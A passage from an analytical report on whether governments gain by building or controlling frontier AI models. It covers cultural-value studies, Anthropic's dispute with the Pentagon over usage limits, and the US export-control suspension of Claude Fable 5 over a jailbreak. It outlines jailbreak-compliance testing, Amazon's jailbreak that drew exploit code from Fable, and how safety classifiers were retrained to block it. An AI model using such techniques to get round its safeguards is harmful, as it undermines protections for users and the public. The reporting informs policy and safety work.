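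The same team also tested safety by putting ten harmful requests, on topics such as crime and self-harm, into each of 75 "jailbreak" prompts, which are texts designed to trick a model into complying. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 complied in 15.6 per cent of the attempts. The rates for models from smaller companies with a mainly domestic market were between 32.2 and 73.6 per cent, and the Thai and Nordic versions of Llama complied roughly two to three times as often as the original. The study used only one method of attack, and other methods might rank the models differently. But further training is known to weaken a model's refusals, and a small developer has fewer people to restore them. A government that backs a national model gains authority over its developer's safety practice, but may still get a less safe model than the one its citizens were already using.

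All these models are now about two years old or more, and several generations have followed them. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from 13 places to find out whether models draw on local knowledge better in the local language or in English. A model may recall facts about Greece best in Greek and still answer badly because its Greek is poor, so comparing scores alone doesn't separate access to local knowledge from language skill.

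Their method separates the two with a standard model from educational testing. The probability of a right answer is σ(θ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, θ is the AI model's ability in a given language and on a given type of question, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They calculate the gap in ability between the local language and English, first on questions about the local culture and then on general questions that need no local knowledge. The general gap shows how well the model handles the language itself. Subtracting it from the cultural gap leaves the part that comes from better access to local knowledge.

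On general questions, every model in the main comparison did better in English than in other languages, including Chinese and French. On cultural questions, results were mixed until the researchers adjusted for this general weakness in other languages. After the adjustment, the local language did better than English in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and place. Models usually have more knowledge of a culture than their answers in its language show.

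Country of origin made a clear difference. On cultural questions, the gap in favour of the local language was 0.79 larger for Chinese models in Chinese than for all other models in Chinese. The figure was 0.94 for models from the United Arab Emirates in Arabic and 0.32 for French models in French. To illustrate the Chinese figure, if a model has an even chance of answering a cultural question correctly in English, its chance in Chinese is about 74 per cent if the model is Chinese and about 57 per cent if it is foreign. Most of the advantage remained after the correction for language skill (0.70, 0.60 and 0.30). The samples were small, with six Chinese models, three French and two from the Emirates. For two models that European developers built for many languages, the corrected advantage disappeared.

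These figures compare each model's performance in the local language with its own performance in English. They don't show that a Chinese model knows more about China than GPT-5.4 does, since a model with modest knowledge in both languages can still have a large gap between them. The four closed frontier models in the study also answered most cultural questions better in the local language than in English. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill in other languages, which lets them use their local knowledge. So the home advantage is real, but a foreign frontier model also gains from the local language and may well start from a higher level.

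Further training of existing models had uneven effects. Zhang and colleagues found that five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all did better on cultural questions in the target language than in English. For Greek and Polish, the corrected advantage was also larger than in general-purpose models, which suggests that the adapted models had gained local knowledge. For Persian and Arabic it was slightly smaller, so the training seems mainly to have improved the models' command of the language. The handicap on general questions is greatest for languages with little digital text, such as Nepali and Telugu, and their speakers probably have the most to gain from further training, whoever does it.

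*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing values themselves. It presents Re³Culture, a dataset collected from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in Hofstede's questionnaire and another by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures ten basic values such as security, tradition and self-direction. They also picked realistic questions that they thought revealed something about their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each case and wrote an answer. They did this once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expected.

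The researchers then gave the questionnaires and situated questions to three groups of models. The general-purpose group included GPT-5.6, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The regional group had two Japanese models, two Korean models and Singapore's SEA-LION, some of which build on foreign open-weight models. The third group consisted of 22 versions of a single Qwen model, each trained on material about one of the four countries. As a baseline, the researchers measured how much random subsets of the human participants differed from the full national sample.

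Without special instructions, the models matched the national samples poorly. Telling them to answer as members of the culture improved the match in all three groups, but a substantial gap remained between the models and the random human subsets. Neither developing models in the region nor training them on cultural data closed the gap. The adapted versions were trained on only 222 to about 2,000 examples each, some of which came from other AI models. A large national programme could do better, but it would need far more evidence of what its citizens value than researchers have gathered so far.

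### What a simple instruction can do

A government or business that uses a foreign model can add a line to the prompt telling it to answer from the point of view of, say, contemporary Japan. This costs almost nothing and needs no training capacity, so if it worked well, countries would lose much of the cultural reason to train their own models.

Luther and Brown tried it for six countries. Seven of their eight models moved closer to the target cultures overall. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most among the models that started with a clear profile. Its total distance from the six countries fell about 24 per cent, from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 moved away from the target for five of the six countries.

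| Culture named in the instruction | Change in the models' total distance from it |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

The instruction therefore closed about a fifth of the gap in the best cases. No model, including the two from DeepSeek, came close to China even when told to. When told to be French, all eight models ended up nearer to the United States than to France. Mistral Large, the only French model, finished 212 points from France, while GPT-4, an old American model, finished 129 points away, so on this measure French users would have done better giving the instruction to GPT-4.

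In the Re³Culture tests, naming the culture brought the models closer to people's questionnaire answers, but not consistently to their answers on the practical questions that participants had chosen, which are more like what people ask a chatbot. Part of the gain on the questionnaires may come from a change of language, because for Japan, China and South Korea, Yao and colleagues compared models tested in English without the culture named to models tested in the local language with it named.

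An instruction can't supply knowledge that a model lacks or fails to use. Spliethöver and colleagues named a country in the prompt and asked models whether people there would recognise a given statement as a stereotype. The models answered yes far too often. For the United States, with prompts in English, they correctly rejected only 13 to 21 per cent of the statements that are not familiar stereotypes there. GPT-5.2, an American model, rejected 13 per cent with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, no better than Alibaba's Qwen. Mistral's rate doubled to 42 per cent when the researchers asked about the same American stereotypes in Chinese. A Chinese prompt is very unlikely to make a model draw more on American culture, so some of the effects that researchers attribute to culture may come from how a model handles a particular language or prompt.

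### Origin, surveys and national averages

The effect of a developer's nationality is hard to isolate. Chinese companies train on more Chinese text, hire Chinese staff, obey Chinese law and sell largely to Chinese users, and any of these could shape a model. Outside the United States and China, national models also tend to be small, so a comparison with GPT-4o tests size as much as origin. In an ideal experiment, teams in two countries would each build a model of the same size from the same data. Nobody has done this, and nobody is likely to do it at frontier scale. The nearest substitutes hold the starting model fixed, as in the comparisons of Typhoon with Llama and of the 22 versions of Qwen. They show what extra training adds, but not what a country would gain by choosing the data for the starting model.

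Surveys are also a poor guide to what people want in a particular case. Yao and colleagues used people's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire to predict which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation, and were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities depend heavily on the subject. Averaged across the four cultures, participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on questions of law and justice, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in choices about their own lives. A model could therefore match a country's survey results exactly and still give its citizens advice at odds with their priorities in a given situation.

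The same answer can also reflect different values. One participant in Singapore and one in China wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about accuracy, and the second about public safety and social order. Their answers would look the same in a test that records only agreement or disagreement, such as the one in the debate-statement study.

This makes it harder for a country to teach a model its values through post-training. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers, and a ministry might hire its own citizens to do this. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons users gave for such choices in an existing collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness, so citizens' choices would mostly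 teach the model to be helpful. To teach it what they value, the developer would have to ask them about values explicitly, which is slower and costs more.

A national average also hides disagreement within the country. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the typical difference between groups in the same country, divided by age, sex, region or ethnicity, was 0.306, almost as large as the 0.354 between countries. When the researchers gave the models profiles of individual participants to imitate, the models' answers showed less of this variety and matched some groups better than others. They were generally closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people, and in Singapore closer to those of the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians.

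The models were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what the participants themselves valued. Yao and colleagues warn that these perceived expectations can repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in people's own priorities. A government that ordered a model with national values would have to decide whether it meant the values people hold or the ones they think their community expects, and officials may well find the second kind easier to write down.

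## Who sets the rules on how a model may be used

Even if a model suits a country's values, the uses its army or police want may be prohibited. The developer's usage policy applies by default, though a large customer can negotiate other terms in a contract. The developer can enforce its rules by training the model to refuse certain requests and by adding filters. The law of the country where the customer operates also applies, whatever the developer permits.

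Developers can enforce some of these limits much better than others. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this difference for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic monitors the commercial version in real time and can sometimes intervene. Since March 2025, American national security agencies have had a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model it has handed over, so it must rely on the customer's promise to follow the usage policy.

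The policy for military users was looser than the commercial one. It allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The surveillance ban did not protect Germans or Japanese people, and their governments had no part in the argument that followed.

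### From a contract dispute to a blacklisting

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they discussed putting Claude on the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but not the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

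Anthropic gave its reasons in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It thought that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which would make a promise to obey the law insufficient.

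The department said it wanted to do neither of these things. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier having a veto. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military does.

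They also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic wrote in March that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions covered only broad areas of use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told the court that the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer during an operation could reasonably see it as a veto.

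On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise national security systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, even though the label would have marked it as a danger.

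Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they did not reach one.

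### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
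| Why the government acted | to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | designation unlawful | designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government had justified its actions in a four-page memo that cited a risk of hidden back doors, but its lawyers had since backed away from that claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin blocked the wider ban, including Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

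The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the designation under the 2018 Act. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On this reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

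The evidence of such refusals was not strong. In California, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But Katsas's concern does not depend on that incident, because no customer can fully inspect what training has put into a model. Every government that buys from an outside developer has the same reason to worry.

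In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, had argued the opposite after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses.

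On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They complained that Hegseth had announced his decision first and supplied the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

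In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risk for contractors that rely on Claude.

### Contract terms for the rest of the government

The General Services Administration, which gave up most of its neutrality rules, also tried to set the terms on which civilian agencies could use AI. Its draft clause of March 2026 would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Baker Botts. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, so a vendor's usage policy would have had little effect once an agency had signed a contract.

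Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June redraft pulled back from this licence. The original proposal therefore never took effect. The provision on conflicting terms did take effect, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final clause still prevails over all of a contractor's commercial agreements. But the clause contains no express right to every lawful use, so a vendor can probably still prohibit a particular use, because the prohibition would not necessarily conflict with the clause. Hegseth's January order goes further, but it covers only his own department's contracts.

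### What the home government could and could not do

Any government can stop buying from a supplier, but a small country that did so would lose the model and do the supplier little harm. The American government can do far more damage because so many companies work for it. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue and between half and all of its defence-related income. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. These are Anthropic's own estimates as a litigant, and the California court suspended the ban within a month, so nobody knows what the full cost would have been.

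Washington also had the Defense Production Act, which no foreign government could use against an American company. Hegseth never invoked it, and it might not have worked. A court might have limited its use, and an order to supply Claude without contractual restrictions would not by itself have changed what Anthropic had trained the model to refuse.

Anthropic was able to keep its two limits despite this pressure, partly because the government wanted its models. In April, about a month after the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying Mythos, and senior White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Amodei. But the government could also turn to OpenAI and other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal to allow some uses of Claude did not necessarily stop the military from using AI for them.

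An American company will sometimes refuse its own government, so Washington does not fully control how American models are used. This offers dependent states only limited reassurance, because the dispute concerned the American military and the rights of Americans, and American courts are deciding it under American law. A law-firm analysis published in July (Mondaq, 2026) considered the dispute alongside that summer's restriction on foreign users. It concluded that the American government was seeking unrestricted use of advanced AI for itself while limiting access for businesses and governments abroad.

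### What other countries have obtained

Foreign governments have mostly negotiated over language, education and the location of data. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for such agreements. It offered partner countries help building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and money for local start-ups. In return, the countries would invest in the company's wider data-centre project. OpenAI said it would coordinate the infrastructure agreements with the US government, so even a deal with a private company could depend on Washington's approval.

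Estonia had arranged a few months earlier to give older secondary school pupils an education version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI later described a pilot there that took account of local curricula and teaching methods. In Germany, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a public-sector service in September 2025. It was to run on a cloud operated by an SAP subsidiary and built on Microsoft technology. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025, but it is not legally binding.

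These arrangements affect how a model teaches, which language it handles well or where it runs, but the developer still sets the limits on use. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out persecution and mass surveillance for every customer, and stated that adapting ChatGPT to a country could not override the document's firmer rules, except where the law required it. The Pentagon had persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions before their talks failed. The published terms of these national agreements include no concession nearly as large.

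Adapting a model has value. An Estonian teacher probably cares more about whether it fits the curriculum than about Anthropic's position on weapons, and a government that wants a model for schools and tax offices may never need a use that the developer prohibits. Usage limits matter most to armies, intelligence services and police forces, which are also least able to accept a foreign company's refusal.

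### Regulating use without training a model

The exception for legal requirements in OpenAI's document supports a strong objection to the case for training models at home. A country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, wherever the model was made. It can forbid its police from using face recognition or require a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis. The EU's AI Act bans several uses.

Such rules can also change the product, even when the country that sets them has no frontier laboratory, as in Italy. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used an ordinary privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training.

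OpenAI was free to leave, however, and for those four weeks Italians had no official access to ChatGPT. In 2024 Meta also withheld from EU users its Llama models that could process images, and blamed uncertainty about European regulation. A foreign supplier can stay out of a country's market rather than accept its conditions for selling a model.

Laws are even less able to secure a use that the developer forbids. If a European army wanted Claude for a fully autonomous weapon, its parliament could make the weapon legal, but Anthropic could still refuse. The army would then need another supplier or a model it could run and alter itself. Domestic law also does not control how other governments use a model. A European parliament can ban mass surveillance by its own police, but cannot stop the American military from using an American model to analyse intelligence about Europeans.

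## What a home government can make its laboratories do before release

The government with authority over a developer can try to test a model, delay it or ask for changes before the public gets it, whereas a law on use applies once people have the model. American officials did all three in the summer of 2026, although the United States has no single federal law on developing or using AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out. They relied on voluntary agreements, private requests and one binding order under export-control law.

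### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department started with agreements in which OpenAI and Anthropic promised its standards agency, NIST, access to major new models for testing before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out other frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with NIST's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 5 May 2026, according to advice to the White House from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). CAISI could examine models under these agreements but had no power to block their release.

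By then the White House wanted a more formal process, because Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but backed out hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). On 2 June he signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes a review that starts with a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".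 The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long the public then waits. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so the review would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The whole process is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

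Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

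The list of trusted partners is just as obscure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a place on it as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America and reports widespread confusion about the programme outside the administration. A bank that gets a frontier model weeks before its rivals can repair its own software first, and may find other uses for the head start. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, points out that without public rules the government could give one political party early access before an election and refuse it to the other. He has no evidence that anyone has done this.

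### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had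 no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but it did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's fuller account, which was that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Officials had reportedly also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei had resisted. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that after the dispute ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American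 interests. He did not define the term, which could mean much more than repairing one safeguard.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Before the launch, American officials, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow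 jailbreak justified a recall.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, and it complained that the directive met none of these conditions.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

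On that day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies named in an annex. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the annex "at any time", and Fable remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

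Meanwhile Anthropic worked on Fable's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic was a little less dismissive of the jailbreak than in its first statement. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. But when Anthropic gave eight other models the same exploit task, all of them could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

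Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's involvement. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the first version justified a worldwide withdrawal, especially since CAISI belongs to the department that ordered it.

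Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests. Anthropic made these promises publicly just after losing its best product for nearly three weeks, and no published order lists them as conditions.

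### Whether export law covers a hosted model

The directive was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The procedure is fast and needs no public consultation, but it works only if the company is exporting something.

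Anthropic's users receive answers to their prompts but never the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether this kind of access counts as an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules treat only a "release" of technology or source code as an export. In 2016 the department explained that merely being able to access a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably be a release, but letting her ask Fable a question looks much more like providing a cloud computing service.

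The government's best reply is that access can transfer some of what the weights contain through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the essay, the argument is weak because giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form a computer runs does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

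The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That would solve the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop.

The order was also oddly broad. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to all foreign nationals. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the control list, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025. Sanctions law would have been no easier to use, because it protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

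The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the order lasted only one more week, which left the court little time to decide whether it was legal. Doubts about its legality had made no practical difference, because Anthropic complied the evening it received the order rather than risk prosecution.

Americans lost access too, which gave users abroad some protection because Anthropic's domestic customers had a reason to complain. That protection depended on Anthropic being unable to verify users' nationality, a technical gap that companies can close. If Anthropic closes it, it could comply with the next such order by cutting off only foreigners. Lutnick's annex of 26 June, which listed approved American organisations, already came close to this.

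### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In a statement quoted by The National, the company described the limited preview as a short-term step and the best route to a wider launch within weeks. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the wider launch.

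No published order required OpenAI to wait those twelve days. It could have refused in principle, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Commentators who rarely agree on regulation have concluded that the system is not really voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only", and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as an involuntary approval regime. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic and is now a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

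In public, however, the administration favoured self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for breaking into other systems, to have internal teams and outside auditors check these controls, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the year.

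The accord creates no new legal duties, but the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises this possibility but objects that the accord does not define when the government may step in.

| Instrument | Can a developer refuse? | What is public |
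|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Yes | Their existence, but not necessarily the results |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Formally, yes | The order, but not the framework (as of mid-October) |
| Trusted-partner list | Unclear | Very little |
| Export-control letter of 12 June | No | The letter, which Bloomberg obtained, but no criteria |
| Request to delay GPT-5.6 | Formally, yes | OpenAI's description of it |
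| Accord of 29 September | Yes | The text |

### What Washington gained

Anthropic had held out for months against the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it changed Fable's safeguards in less than three weeks. The Pentagon had threatened its sales to the government and to military contractors, while Lutnick stopped it from selling its best model to anyone. He also wanted a concession Anthropic could make more easily, since the company already favoured strong safeguards and government testing. So a home government can make a company change a safety measure and delay a release, at least when the company does not regard the change as a matter of principle.

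It is much less clear that this made anyone safer. The new classifier blocks a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have had classified evidence to the contrary but has published none. The twelve-day delay to GPT-5.6 may have been more useful, if early partners spent it repairing their systems. Defenders elsewhere were worse off, because organisations that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software could not use it for two weeks or more.

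The lack of criteria also limits what the government can achieve with these powers. A developer that knew the threshold could build its safeguards to meet it before release. If it doesn't know the threshold, it has to guess, or ask officials privately and hope they don't change their minds. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the administration simply wanted to hurt a company it disliked. OpenAI's treatment counts somewhat against this, since it was on better terms with the White House and still had to wait. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution three days after launching.

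### China's powers over release

China's government already requires companies to complete a security assessment and filing before a public launch. Companies can read the rules in advance, so on paper the process is more predictable than the American one.

But its tests mainly concern what a model says, not whether it can break into a network. When AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Moonshot had released the model the week before. Chinese officials either did not look for this problem or did not consider it a reason to hold the model back.

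Chinese regulators also have little formal say over a model offered only to foreigners, because the 2023 Measures don't cover it. The export controls on model weights that China proposed in October would fill part of this gap and give Beijing a power over foreign users similar to the one Lutnick claimed. Chinese officials can presumably make private requests, as the White House did to OpenAI, but a Chinese company would probably be less willing to announce such a request as bad news.

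### Whether a champion makes its government lenient

These powers matter only if a government is willing to use them. A government with a successful AI company may be reluctant to, for fear of losing the jobs, prestige and independence it expects from the company. Training frontier models at home could therefore make a country less willing to use the authority over safety that it gains.

The best-known example comes from the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act. That June, the European Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. In November, when negotiators seemed close to a compromise, France, Germany and Italy opposed such rules. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

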